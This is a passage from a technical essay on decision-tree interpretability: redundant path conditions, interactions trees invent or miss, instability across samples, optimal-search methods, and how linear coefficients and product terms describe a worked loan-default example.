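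To recover the effect from the tree, a reader has to collect the three thresholds from different places and put them in order. The thresholds divide objects into those with one syllable, two to four, five to nine, and ten or more. The reader then has to check that all six comparisons between these four bands point the same way. If a split on another variable lies above one of the thresholds in the tree, that threshold applies only to some objects of the relevant length.

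Something similar would happen in the loan tree if it recorded debt in dollars and set the threshold at \$8,000 for low-income applicants and \$20,000 for high-income applicants with short tenure. Raising debt from \$5,000 to \$10,000 would add 40 points at low income and change nothing at high income. Raising it from \$10,000 to \$25,000 would change nothing at low income and subtract 10 points for high-income applicants with short tenure. The effect of more debt in this tree therefore depends on the starting amount, the final amount and the values of the other variables.

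The single slope is shorter partly because it assumes more than the tree does. It requires the effect to follow a straight line and be the same for everyone. If the effect of length levelled off after ten syllables, the tree could represent that, unlike the slope. Gries also accepts that trees can easily display interactions among four variables, which few researchers would put into a regression, but doubts that many researchers have predictions that detailed.

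### Conditions that a path does not need

The one-sentence summary of the clause-order tree omits the tree's first split, which separates causal from temporal subordinate clauses. This condition is unnecessary in the summary because every clause in these data that begins with "after" or "when" is temporal. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that unnecessary conditions of this general kind are common.

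Their definition starts from what we can call a sufficient reason, a set of conditions that guarantees the predicted class whatever values the remaining variables take. Suppose a path predicts class $c$ and requires each variable $x_i$ on it to have a value in some set $S_i$. Let $\kappa(x)$ be the class that the tree predicts for case $x$. A set $X$ of variables from the path is a sufficient reason if

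$$\text{for every case } x:\quad \big(x_i \in S_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = c.$$

A reason for a tree's prediction is a set of conditions that guarantees it. The complete path to a leaf is always a reason, but it is redundant if a smaller set of its conditions is also a reason. A reason is irreducible if dropping any one of its conditions would end the guarantee.

One of their examples comes from a textbook tree that predicts whether a person will read or skip a post in a discussion.

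```
Is the post short?
├── No:  skips
└── Yes: Is it a follow-up?
         ├── No:   reads
         └── Yes:  Is the author known?
                   ├── No:   skips
                   └── Yes:  reads
```

The path for a short follow-up by a known author has three conditions, but two are enough, because the tree predicts "reads" for a short post by a known author whether it is a follow-up or starts a new thread. Whether a post is a follow-up matters only when the author is unknown. But the tree splits on follow-ups before it splits on authors, so posts by known authors pass through that split too.

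Whether a path is redundant depends on whether the leaves show percentages or classes. If the loan tree's leaves show percentages, none of its five paths is redundant, because dropping any condition would allow a different percentage. If they show classes at the 50% cutoff, four of the five paths are redundant. "High income" alone guarantees "no default", so the three high-income paths do not need their conditions on tenure and debt. "Low debt" alone also guarantees "no default", so the path for low income and low debt does not need its condition on income. Izza and colleagues study classes, so their figures do not measure redundancy in trees that people read for probabilities.

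Even trees optimised to be small and accurate contain redundant paths. In one such tree, for the game of tic-tac-toe, a path requires X to have the two right-hand corners but not the centre or the two left-hand corners. Izza and colleagues check all eight combinations for the centre and left-hand corners and find that the class never changes as long as X has the right-hand corners, so three of the path's five conditions are unnecessary. In the four trees they examine from two tools for building optimal sparse trees, between 55% and 75% of paths are redundant.

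A better algorithm cannot always remove redundant conditions from a tree's paths. For example, suppose an alarm should sound if at least one of $m$ sensors is on, which is the OR function. Whichever sensor a tree tests first, "on" leads straight to an alarm and "off" leaves the same problem with one sensor fewer. Every exact tree is therefore a chain, and its longest path to an alarm requires $m-1$ sensors to be off and the last one to be on. The last condition would be enough by itself, so with 20 sensors, 19 of the path's 20 conditions are redundant.

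Izza and colleagues also show that trees without any redundancy can represent only a restricted class of functions. XOR is in this class because both variables are necessary on every path. A tree for AND always has a redundant path, because it has to test one variable first, and that test turns out to be unnecessary if the other variable is false. Redundancy therefore does not measure interaction, since XOR has a larger interaction than AND but its tree has no redundant path.

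To find out how common redundancy is, the team ran two tree-learning tools, Interpretable AI and ITI, on 67 public datasets.

| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths, average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible cases on redundant paths, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Possible cases on redundant paths, highest | 89% | 98% |

Individual trees differ widely from the averages. With Interpretable AI, 73% of the 23 paths in a tree for a lending dataset were redundant, while a tree with 61 paths for another dataset had no redundant paths. The second and third rows count possible combinations of values, many of which may be rare or absent among real cases, so they don't measure how often an actual applicant would get an unnecessarily long explanation. The researchers also found at least one redundant path in each of 24 example trees from textbooks and other publications.

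A few variables can be enough to guarantee the class at the end of a long path. In a deep ITI tree for thyroid data, one path has 40 conditions, but five or six variables are enough. Part of the difference is probably due to repeated tests of the same numerical variable, because each test counts as a condition but the variable counts only once.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. That condition matters because interpretability has no commonly accepted rigorous definition, as *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) observes. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) acknowledges that a path with redundant conditions is still correct, but regards the redundancy as a problem in itself. In medicine, for example, an unnecessary condition could draw a doctor's attention away from the symptoms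 that determine the diagnosis.

### Removing the unnecessary conditions

Software can shorten the paths using algorithms from Izza and colleagues. One algorithm drops a condition from a path and searches the tree for a leaf with a different class that the remaining conditions still allow. If it finds one, it restores the condition; otherwise, it leaves the condition out. It then tries the next condition.

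For the short follow-up by a known author, the algorithm first drops "short", but a long post leads to "skips", so it puts the condition back. It then drops "follow-up" and leaves it out, because every short post by a known author still leads to "reads". Dropping "known author" would allow a short follow-up by an unknown author, which leads to "skips", so the algorithm keeps that condition. The remaining conditions are "short" and "known author".

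Removing the redundant conditions from one path takes time that grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of variables. In the experiments, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI. The resulting reason is irreducible but may not be the shortest, because dropping the conditions in another order can give a different reason. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard.

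McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, instead simplify the whole tree at once. They turn it into a minimal list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of conditions joined by "and", none of them unnecessary. For the tree about posts, the prediction is "reads" if the post is short and starts a new thread, or if it is short and the author is known.

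The list also removes the order of the questions, which matters when a value is missing. If a tree for "A and B" tests A first, a reader who does not know A cannot get past the first question, even if B is false and the answer has to be "no". McTavish and colleagues found that many near-optimal trees differ only in their layout. For a dataset on whether people were arrested again within two years of leaving prison, there were about 12,800 near-optimal trees but only about 2,100 different sets of predictions. Across four datasets, the number of different sets of predictions was between 8% and 20% of the number of trees. A reader comparing two of these trees could easily mistake a difference in layout for a difference in predictions.

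Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) prove in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* that the method McTavish and colleagues use needs exponential time and memory for some trees. They give polynomial-time algorithms for finding irreducible reasons, making predictions when values are missing, and checking whether two trees always agree. McTavish and colleagues had argued that their method is efficient for trees with few leaves, which are the trees people are most likely to read. So computing time is not a serious obstacle to removing redundancy from an ordinary tree.

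### Why a shorter reason is not an effect

A sufficient reason guarantees a class, whereas an effect is a change in the prediction. A condition can therefore be an essential part of the reason for a case's prediction without having any effect on that prediction. For example, a short post that starts a new thread and comes from a known author reaches "reads" by a path with two conditions, "short" and "new thread". Neither is redundant. Without "new thread", the path would not guarantee "reads", because a short follow-up by an unknown author leads to "skips". But if this post were a follow-up, the prediction would still be "reads", since its author is known.

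The reason also depends on the tree's layout. We could test the author before the follow-up question without changing any prediction. The path for this post would then be "short" and "known author", and the reason would no longer include the thread. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) notes that trees representing the same classifier can give different shortened paths. Conditional effects do not depend on the layout, because we calculate them from the predictions alone.

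Contrastive explanations come closer to showing a variable's effect. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) defines one as a set of variables whose values could be changed to give the case a different class. For the short follow-up by a known author, changing either the length or the author alone could do this. A set with just one variable identifies a conditional effect on the class, but only for that case, and another post may have different contrastive explanations. It also doesn't show how much a probability would change.

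The simplified list for a whole tree is more informative, because it can show whether a variable's effect ever changes direction. In the example about posts, changing a post to a follow-up never turns "skips" into "reads". The simplified list shows this because it includes "new thread" but not "follow-up". In the original tree, "follow-up" appears on one of the two paths to "reads", which might suggest that being a follow-up sometimes makes a person more likely to read a post.

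In any tree with two classes and yes-or-no variables, a variable's effect on the class reverses exactly when both of its values appear in the list. If an alternative in the list requires high debt, then changing debt from high to low must turn a "yes" into a "no" for some applicant, since otherwise the condition would be unnecessary. If another alternative requires low debt, changing debt from low to high must do the same for some other applicant. At the 22% cutoff, the loan tree predicts default if income is low and debt is high, or if income is high, tenure is short and debt is low. Income and debt each appear with both values, so their effects reverse, while tenure appears only as "short", so its effect does not.

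At the 50% cutoff, the list has only one entry, low income and high debt, and shows neither reversal. If the leaves show percentages, the loan tree has no redundancy to remove, and a reader still has to compare leaves to see that high debt adds 40 points for one applicant and subtracts 10 for another.

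## Interactions a tree invents and interactions it misses

Comparing leaves shows which interactions a tree's predictions contain, but the data may not contain the same ones. This is a problem for anyone who uses a tree to discover interactions, as people have done since the earliest tree programs. Morgan and Sonquist (1963) observed that methods for analysing surveys had gained much of their efficiency by assuming additivity, and proposed a method with "no restrictions on interaction effects". Their program, the Automatic Interaction Detector, repeatedly split a sample in two, each time using the variable that most reduced the prediction error. CART works in much the same way.

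*History and Future of Binary Segmentation Programs*, by Morgan, Solenberger and Nagara, shows a tree that a later version of the program built for the hourly earnings of 5,235 heads of families. The tree first separates college graduates, who earned \$19.48 on average, from everyone else, who earned \$10.81. Its last two splits are based on where people live.

| Group | Cases | Average hourly earnings |
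|---|---|---|
| Married male graduates aged 30–39 | 329 | \$16.86 in the state where they grew up, \$25.30 in another state |
| Married men aged 35 or over with some college but no degree | 412 | \$17.83 near a city of at least 25,000 people, \$12.82 elsewhere |

Morgan and colleagues conclude that graduates need to move to a different state, while other people need to live in or near a large city. The tree doesn't support such a broad interaction, because it compares movers with non-movers only among married male graduates in their thirties. Moving might pay just as well for people without degrees, since a missing split means only that the program made other splits or stopped. Late splits like this one are also the least reliable. Morgan and colleagues call the first splits of such a tree extremely reliable, but warn that the last few may be idiosyncratic unless the user checks them on a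 separate sample.

Critics raised both problems early on. According to *the use of classification and regression trees*, Einhorn suggested the method might "make sense out of noise", and Doyle noted that it does not determine the net effect of each factor.

### A strong variable that gets in the way

Gries constructed 20 cases in which common tree algorithms miss a simple interaction. The predictors are P1 (a or b), P2 (e or f) and P3 (m or n), and the outcome is x or y.

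| P1 | P2 | P3 | Cases with outcome x | Cases with outcome y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | e | m | 5 | 0 |
| a | e | n | 0 | 3 |
| a | f | m | 0 | 0 |
| a | f | n | 2 | 0 |
| b | e | m | 1 | 0 |
| b | e | n | 0 | 1 |
| b | f | m | 0 | 6 |
| b | f | n | 2 | 0 |

P2 and P3 together determine the outcome, so anyone who knows both can ignore P1. The outcome is x when P2 is e and P3 is m, or when P2 is f and P3 is n, and it is y otherwise. But taken alone, P1 predicts 70% of the cases correctly, P2 60% and P3 only 50%. The Gini impurity is 0.50 before any split. Splitting on P1 lowers it to 0.42, splitting on P2 lowers it to 0.48, and splitting on P3 leaves it unchanged. A greedy algorithm therefore splits on P1 first and never goes back to check whether another first split would have been better.

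Gries ran three algorithms from the statistical software R with their default settings. One of them, ctree, splits only where a statistical test finds a significant association.

| Algorithm | Variables used with 20 cases | Accuracy with 20 cases | Accuracy with 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| tree | P1, then P3 | 75% | 100% |
| rpart | P1 | 70% | 100% |
| ctree | None | 50% | 100% |

With 200 cases, made by copying the original 20 ten times, every algorithm classifies every case correctly. But every tree still begins with P1, which makes a two-way interaction look like a three-way one. Pruning reduces the accuracy of the first two trees to 85% and leaves P1 at the top.

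If we apply the Gini rule to these data until every leaf is pure, we get a tree with seven leaves, although a tree that used only P2 and P3 would need four. The seven-leaf tree splits on P1 first, but P1 changes its prediction only for cases with f and m. Every case in the data with a and m has outcome x, so the tree stops there without splitting on P2. It therefore predicts x for a case with a, f and m, although the rule based on P2 and P3 gives y. If P1 is b instead of a, the tree predicts y. A reader who compared these leaves would correctly conclude that P1 sometimes changes the tree's prediction, but the data contain no case with a, f and m to support that effect.

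Gries fixes this by giving the algorithms three extra predictors, one for each pair of the original variables. The predictor for P2 and P3 has the four values em, en, fm and fn. Every tree then uses only that predictor and classifies every case correctly, with 20 cases as well as with 200. This is easy with three variables, but 50 variables form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so the analyst needs some idea of which combinations to include.

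Some researchers look for interactions by growing a tree and then adding the ones it displays to a regression. Gries advises against this because a tree rarely makes clear which interactions to include, and these trees would suggest the wrong one. Significance tests are also misleading if the analyst has already used the same data to choose what to test.

The example is deliberately artificial, and Gries doesn't present it as typical. But in language data a few values are often very frequent, and Gries thinks their association with the outcome is quite likely to outweigh more informative combinations of variables.

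### Exclusive-or

P2 has some predictive power of its own, but in the exclusive-or case neither variable does. Suppose that 40% of loan applicants default if exactly one of income and debt is high, and 10% default otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common, the default rate is 25% at either level of income and at either level of debt. The Gini impurity is therefore 0.375 both before and after a split on either variable. An algorithm that requires each split to lower the impurity stops at once and predicts 25% for everyone. If it did split on income, splitting both groups on debt would then lower the impurity to 0.33.

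CART misses the exclusive-or function because its search fails. *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) points out that the function is itself a tree with two levels of splits, so CART could represent it perfectly if the search found those splits.

In a real sample, chance makes some variables look slightly useful, and an algorithm that keeps splitting will choose among them more or less at random. It could still happen to split on income, which would reveal the effect of debt. But suppose there are 1,000 candidate variables and a million cases. If each split halves the cases, a path can have only about 20 splits, and 20 random choices include income or debt only about 4% of the time.

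Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, prove a general version of this argument. They assume $d$ independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to be yes or no, of which only a few affect the outcome. To learn exclusive-or, a greedy tree needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with $d$, whatever the stopping or pruning rule, while a number that grows with $\log d$ is enough for the tree that fits the data best. They study trees that predict numbers by reducing the variance, but the result also applies to trees that predict two classes, because the Gini impurity is twice the variance of an outcome coded as 0 or 1.

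They also describe which interactions a greedy tree can find. If we code each variable as −1 or +1, we can write any function of the variables as a sum of products. Exclusive-or is the single product $x_1x_2$. Greedy splitting can work only if the products can be ordered so that each one introduces at most one new variable. The function $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ meets this condition, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ have effects of their own and the triple product adds only $x_3$. Exclusive-or fails because its only product introduces two variables at once. The condition is also nearly sufficient, with exceptions when coefficients happen to cancel each other out.

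A very weak average effect causes almost as much trouble as none. In $\alpha x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, the number of cases a greedy tree needs grows at least in proportion to $1/\alpha^2$ as $\alpha$, the effect of $x_1$ alone, shrinks, up to the exponential limit.

It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Exact cancellation depends on the population as well as on the interaction. If 70% of the applicants at each income level in our example had high debt, high income would lower the default rate by 12 percentage points on average, and the algorithm could detect that effect at the first split. Morgan and colleagues once added an option to their program that looked ahead for interactions that offset each other, but dropped it because they never found any. That is some evidence that such interactions are rare in large social surveys, though they don't report how many datasets they searched.

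### Additive effects in a tree

A tree can also display interactions where the population has none. Suppose that five yes-or-no variables each add 10 percentage points to the risk of default:

$$p = 0.10 + 0.10\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5).$$

A linear model needs an intercept and five coefficients, all equal to 0.10. A tree needs 32 leaves because every path has to test all five variables. If one variable is still unknown, the risk could be either of two numbers. If the variables come in the same order on every path, the tree has one split on the first variable, two on the second, then four, eight and 16, for a total of 31. A reader has to check all 16 splits on the last variable to find out that they show the same 10-point effect.

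With real data, the 16 effects would not look the same. Suppose the lender has 3,200 past applicants, 100 for each leaf. The difference between two neighbouring leaves then has a standard error of between 5 and 7 points. On average, about one of the 16 differences will have the wrong sign, and the chance that at least one does is about 65%. The reader would then see a sign reversal, although the variable has the same effect on everyone. An additive linear model uses all 3,200 applicants to estimate each coefficient, which reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points.

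Stopping early or pruning makes the tree smaller but can create another false interaction. If the algorithm keeps the split on the last variable in nine branches and drops it in seven, the variable has no effect on the prediction for applicants in those seven. No strictly increasing change of scale can remove this kind of interaction.

Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, show how inefficient trees are in this situation. They assume that the outcome is a sum of smooth curves, one for each of $s$ relevant numerical variables, plus random noise. Each split tests one variable, and each leaf predicts the average outcome of its cases. The trees are also "honest", which means that one sample determines the splits and another the averages. With $n$ cases, the expected squared error of such a tree cannot shrink faster than

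$$n^{-2/(s+2)}.$$

A rough calculation gives the same rate. Suppose a tree cuts each of the $s$ variables into $k$ intervals, which makes $k^s$ leaves. The true values within a leaf differ from their average, which causes a squared error proportional to $1/k^2$. Noise in the leaf averages adds an error proportional to $k^s/n$, because more leaves mean fewer cases in each. Ignoring constants, the two errors are equal when $k^{s+2} = n$, and each is then $n^{-2/(s+2)}$.

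The best methods designed for additive models have an error that shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$ in large samples, however many variables matter.

| Relevant variables | Factor by which $n$ must grow to halve the tree's bound | Factor for the best additive methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | About 2.8 |
| 20 | 2,048 | About 2.8 |

The difficulty arises because each leaf's prediction is based only on the cases in that leaf, even when the same effect is present in other leaves. Greedy splitting is not the cause, since the bound applies even if someone who already knows the true function chooses the splits.

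Tan and colleagues also ran simulations with 50 variables, of which 10 or 20 mattered. The error of honest CART trees fell at almost the rate of the bound. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary CART, which uses the same sample for the splits and the averages, but its error fell at a similar rate. The error of random forests, which average many trees, fell markedly faster, though still more slowly than that of the best additive methods. For yes-or-no variables the bound has a different form, because a tree with $2^s$ leaves can represent the function exactly.

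### Repeated subtrees

Rules made of "and" and "or" can force a tree to repeat itself too. Pagallo, in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*, uses a rule that is true if A and B are both true, or if C, D and E are all true. This is the smallest tree for it:

```
Is A true?
├── No:  Is C true?
│        ├── No:   false
│        └── Yes:  Is D true?
│                  ├── No:   false
│                  └── Yes:  Is E true?
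│                            ├── No:   false
│                            └── Yes:  true
└── Yes: Is B true?
         ├── Yes:  true
         └── No:   Is C true?
                   ├── No:   false
                   └── Yes:  Is D true?
                             ├── No:   false
                             └── Yes:  Is E true?
```

├── No:   false

└── Yes:  true
```

The questions about C, D and E appear twice, which Pagallo calls the replication problem. A reader has to notice that the two copies are identical to see that they represent a single condition.

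Replication also makes the tree harder to learn. Cases that satisfy C, D and E are split between branches, so the algorithm has fewer cases to learn each copy from. With too few, it chooses a wrong split or stops early. If it learned one copy in full but stopped before E in the other, E's effect would seem to depend on A even when B is false, although in the rule it does not.

Pagallo's remedy is like the one for the 20 cases, except that the algorithm finds the combinations itself. It grows a tree, takes the last two questions before each "true" leaf, and joins them with "and" to make a new variable. Then it grows the tree again with the new variables, and repeats the process until no new ones appear. The tree above shrinks from eight splits to four when "A and B" is a single question, and to two when "C and D and E" is also a single question. On a rule with ten alternatives, the final tree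 had ten splits, one for each.

The method performed poorly on the majority function of 11 variables, which is true if at least six of them are true. A linear model can represent this function with 11 coefficients of 1 and a cutoff of 6, but the smallest tree has 924 leaves. The rule also has many alternatives, so joining questions with "and" doesn't make it short. Pagallo distinguishes this from parity, which extends exclusive-or to more variables and is difficult because no single variable is correlated with the class. The method learned parity exactly for four variables but made little progress with five.

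### A diagonal boundary

Numerical variables cause a similar problem when a rule compares one with another. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give the example of the boundary $y = x$, which a tree breaks into many if-then rules. They consider the result no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose debt is larger than their income, and that the two amounts are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between \$0 and \$100,000. A tree could divide income into 25 bands of \$4,000 and compare debt with the middle of each band. This tree would have 50 leaves and still misclassify 1% of applicants. A linear score, debt minus income, with a cutoff of zero classifies everyone correctly. So does a tree with one split, if the analyst supplies that difference as a variable.

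Sheh and Monteath's comparison with a neural network seems too strong for this case, since a reader who listed the 25 thresholds in order would see them rise with income. But a reader who looked at only a few branches would see several debt limits that look unrelated. Debt and income do interact in the yes-or-no output, because whether a debt of \$50,000 leads to a refusal depends on income, but not in the score, where another \$1,000 of debt always adds 1,000.

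### Small changes in the data

Gries also warns that small changes to a dataset can drastically change the structure of a tree. For example, seven of the 20 cases have P1 = a and outcome x. If we change P1 to b in three of those seven and change nothing else, a split on P1 lowers the Gini impurity only to about 0.495, while a split on P2 still lowers it to 0.48, so the algorithm starts with P2. It then splits on P3 in both branches and finishes with four pure leaves. The new tree does not use P1 at all, whereas the old one had seven leaves and a three-way interaction with P1 at the top.

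The loan tree's most surprising feature, the reversal of debt's effect, would be unstable too. High debt lowers the default rate from 25% to 15% among applicants with high income and short tenure. In a file of 1,000 applicants, this group would include about 125 people with low debt and 125 with high debt, so the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 5 points. An algorithm that kept only splits significant at the 5% level would drop this one in about half of all such files. Two lenders with customers from the same population could easily get trees that differ in whether debt's effect reverses.

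When two variables are strongly correlated, which of them appears in the tree may depend on a few cases, and the other may then seem to have no effect.

Many different trees can often fit the same data about equally well. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) searched six datasets for trees whose score, which combines errors and size, was within 0.01 of the best possible. They confirmed between 27 and 850 such trees per dataset. Some of these may differ only in layout, but a reader who sees a single tree can't tell which of its interactions the others share.

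### What a better search can repair

Greedy splitting now has practical alternatives. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which the best possible trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, and up to 10 points more on some datasets. Finding the best tree can take very long, so their algorithm, SPLIT, searches thoroughly only near the top of the tree, where it matters most. It tries all combinations of splits down to a chosen depth, assuming that any splits below will be greedy. Then it replaces the greedy lower parts with the best possible subtrees. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for a full search.

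This works because greedy choices harm a tree most near the top and little near the leaves. A split can be reliable, in the sense that a new sample would give the same one, and still be a bad start, so this is consistent with the view of Morgan and colleagues that the first splits are the most reliable. For example, in a large sample with the same proportions as Gries's 20 cases, P1 would come first nearly every time, even though it is a bad first split.

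Looking one step ahead is enough to solve that example. The algorithm tries each variable at the top and completes the tree greedily each time. Starting with P2 gives a tree with four leaves and no errors, while starting with P1 gives at most 80% accuracy with two levels of splits. Looking ahead can also solve exclusive-or. Babbar and colleagues prove that for some populations SPLIT is almost always right while a greedy tree is barely better than chance.

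Larger problems are also becoming feasible. In *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*, Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026) grow trees with eight levels of splits on up to 60 million cases. On eight medium and large datasets, their method improved average test accuracy over CART by 3.66%. The method is guaranteed to find the best tree only when the tree has two levels of splits, but two levels are enough to represent an exclusive-or of two variables.

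A better search can't remove repetition that comes from the form of the tree. The best tree for five equal additive effects still has 32 leaves, and Pagallo's rule still needs two copies of the questions about C, D and E. The bound for additive functions still holds because it already allows for the best possible splits. A reader also still can't tell from a better search which of several hundred nearly equal trees to believe.

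An optimal tree may even omit an interaction that a greedy tree shows, because which tree is optimal depends on the score. SPLIT minimises the share of misclassified cases plus a penalty for each leaf. Suppose we apply this score to the loan population with a penalty of 2 percentage points per leaf, a value Babbar and colleagues use in some of their experiments. A single leaf that predicts no default for everyone is wrong for 26.75% of applicants, so its score is 28.75. The best tree has three leaves and predicts default only for applicants with low income and high debt. It is wrong for 21.75% of applicants, so its score is 27.75. Further splits would add to the penalty without reducing the error, because every other group has a default rate below 50%. The best tree therefore does not split on tenure and misses the reversal in debt's effect. The greedy algorithm finds the reversal because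 it scores splits by Gini impurity instead of by misclassifications.

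## What a linear coefficient shows and what it hides

Even when a good search produced the tree, the reader has to compare leaves to work out each variable's effect. In an additive linear model, the reader can look up one number instead, the variable's coefficient. This is possible because the model meets two conditions that a tree doesn't have to meet.

### Why one number is enough

Suppose that variable $j$ changes from $a$ to $b$ and every other variable stays the same. The output of a linear model then changes by

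$$\Big(\beta + w_j b + \sum_{k \ne j} w_k x_k\Big) - \Big(\beta + w_j a + \sum_{k \ne j} w_k x_k\Big) = w_j(b-a).$$

The terms for the other variables cancel because the model is additive, so the effect doesn't depend on their values. The slope is also constant, so the effect depends only on how far the variable moves, $b - a$, and not on where it starts. When both conditions hold, the sign of $w_j$ gives the direction of the effect for every case, and its size gives the amount per unit.

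In a linear model, changing a variable has the same effect whatever the values of the other variables, so a few predictions are enough to work out the rest. For example, if a person knows that a model with 20 yes-or-no variables is linear, they can work out all 1,048,576 predictions from 21 of them, one for a starting case and one for each variable changed alone.

A yes-or-no variable has only two values, so its slope is constant when the other variables are held fixed. The loan tree therefore differs from a linear model only because it isn't additive, meaning that a variable's effect can depend on the values of the others.

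### Form and partition

Räz concludes that reading a linear model's formula and reading a tree's partition of the possible cases are two different paradigms of interpretability. People can read a formula from the bottom up, starting with one variable's contribution, but they have to read a partition from the top down, starting with the whole partition and then moving to the value in each region. Räz also looks for a mathematical property that would explain why both kinds of model are readable, and finds none. Small trees are generally not linear, smooth or continuous, and their predictions can rise and then fall as a variable increases. The only functions that both linear models and trees can represent are constants, such as a tree with no splits.

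That last claim depends on Räz's assumption that the variables are continuous. With yes-or-no variables, the families overlap more. For example, the earlier four-leaf tree that splits on A and B without any interaction is also a linear model. But this seems to me to help Räz's case, because the tree and the formula represent the same function, yet a reader looking for B's effect has to subtract leaf values in two branches of the tree and only has to look at one term in the formula.

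Whether a linear model or a tree is more useful depends on what the reader wants to know. In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that chooses its next action from simple judgements about a scene, such as whether a door is open. They use a tree because a linear model's weights give little insight into how the judgements combine, while a path through the tree lists the conditions behind one action. That is a good reason to use a tree if an engineer wants to find out why the robot made a mistake, but an engineer who wants to know how an open door affects the robot's choices in general has to search the whole tree.

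### An additive model of the loan tree

To see what a coefficient leaves out, we can fit an additive model to the loan tree's eight predictions, choosing the coefficients that make the average squared error as small as possible. In our population each coefficient is simply a difference between two averages. The tree's predictions average 35.5% for applicants with high debt and 18% for those with low debt, so the coefficient of debt is 17.5. In percentage points, the model is

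$$f = 34.5 - 26.5 \cdot \text{income} + 17.5 \cdot \text{debt} - 6.5 \cdot \text{tenure},$$

where 1 stands for high income, high debt and long tenure, and 0 for the opposite.

| Income | Debt | Job tenure | Tree | Additive model | Tree minus additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Short | 20% | 34.5% | −14.5 |
| Low | Low | Long | 20% | 28% | −8 |
| Low | High | Short | 60% | 52% | +8 |
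| Low | High | Long | 60% | 45.5% | +14.5 |
| High | Low | Short | 25% | 8% | +17 |
| High | Low | Long | 7% | 1.5% | +5.5 |
| High | High | Short | 15% | 25.5% | −10.5 |
| High | High | Long | 7% | 19% | −12 |

The formula is much easier to read than the tree, but its debt coefficient of 17.5 points doesn't match the effect for any applicant. In the tree, debt's effect is +40, −10 or 0 points, depending on the applicant's other variables. The income and tenure coefficients also don't match any applicant's effect. The additive model accounts for 65% of the variance in the tree's predictions, and its largest error is 17 points.

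Errors of this size matter for decisions. If the lender predicts default when the estimated risk is above 22%, the two models disagree about four of the eight kinds of applicant. The additive model predicts default for everyone with low income, but the tree puts those with low debt at 20%, below the cutoff. Among applicants with high income and short tenure, the tree predicts default only for those with low debt, while the additive model predicts it only for those with high debt.

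A reader can't see this from the formula alone, because the coefficient would be the same if high debt added 17.5 points for every applicant. To find out whether it does, the reader has to check the data or the model that the formula approximates.

The coefficient also depends on who applies. Here, 17.5 is the average of +40 points for the low-income half of the population and −5 for the high-income half (itself an average of −10 and 0). If 80% of applicants had high income, the coefficient would be 4, and if 95% did, it would be −2.75. Two lenders using the same tree could therefore report debt coefficients with opposite signs. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best linear approximation to a rule can change when the mix of cases changes.

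The same paper gives a reason why leaving out interactions can sometimes help. Suppose the lender opens a branch in another city, where the additive part of the default pattern is the same but every departure from it, listed in the table's last column, shrinks to a fraction $k$ of its original size. The old tree is then off by $1-k$ times each original departure, and the additive model by $k$ times. If $k$ is less than one half, the additive model predicts better. Lin and colleagues prove a more general version. They also stress that this is no reason to discard stable interactions, and that a linear relationship can also change between cities.

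### Adding the interaction back

The usual remedy is a product term. We can multiply income by debt, which gives 1 for applicants with high income and high debt and 0 for everyone else, and fit the model again:

$$f = 23.25 - 4 \cdot \text{income} + 40 \cdot \text{debt} - 6.5 \cdot \text{tenure} - 45 \cdot (\text{income} \times \text{debt}).$$

This model fits far better. It accounts for 97% of the variance, and its largest error is 5.75 points. But the coefficient of debt has risen from 17.5 to 40, because it now describes only low-income applicants. For high-income applicants, the effect of debt is $40 - 45 = -5$. High income lowers the prediction by 49 points among applicants with high debt, but the coefficient of income has shrunk from −26.5 to −4, so a reader who overlooked the product term might think that income hardly matters.

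The choice of which income level to call 0 is arbitrary. If we make high income the reference group instead, the model becomes

$$f = 19.25 + 4 \cdot \text{low income} - 5 \cdot \text{debt} - 6.5 \cdot \text{tenure} + 45 \cdot (\text{low income} \times \text{debt}).$$

Every prediction is the same as before, but the coefficient of debt is now negative.

| How the model codes income | Debt coefficient | What it describes |
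|---|---|---|
| Low = 0, high = 1 | 40 | Debt's effect at low income |
| High = 0, low = 1 | −5 | Debt's effect at high income |
| Low = −0.5, high = 0.5 | 17.5 | The average of the two |

Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, give the general rule that once a model contains product terms, a variable's own coefficient describes its effect only where the variables that multiply it are zero. They therefore advise shifting variables so that zero is a common value in the data. In their example, a model of stroke risk, they subtract 40 from everyone's age, because otherwise the coefficient of a variable that interacts with age would describe its effect on newborns.

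If we add every product that the loan tree needs, the formula reproduces the tree exactly:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f = {} & 20 + 5 \cdot \text{income} + 40 \cdot \text{debt} - 50 \cdot (\text{income} \times \text{debt}) \\
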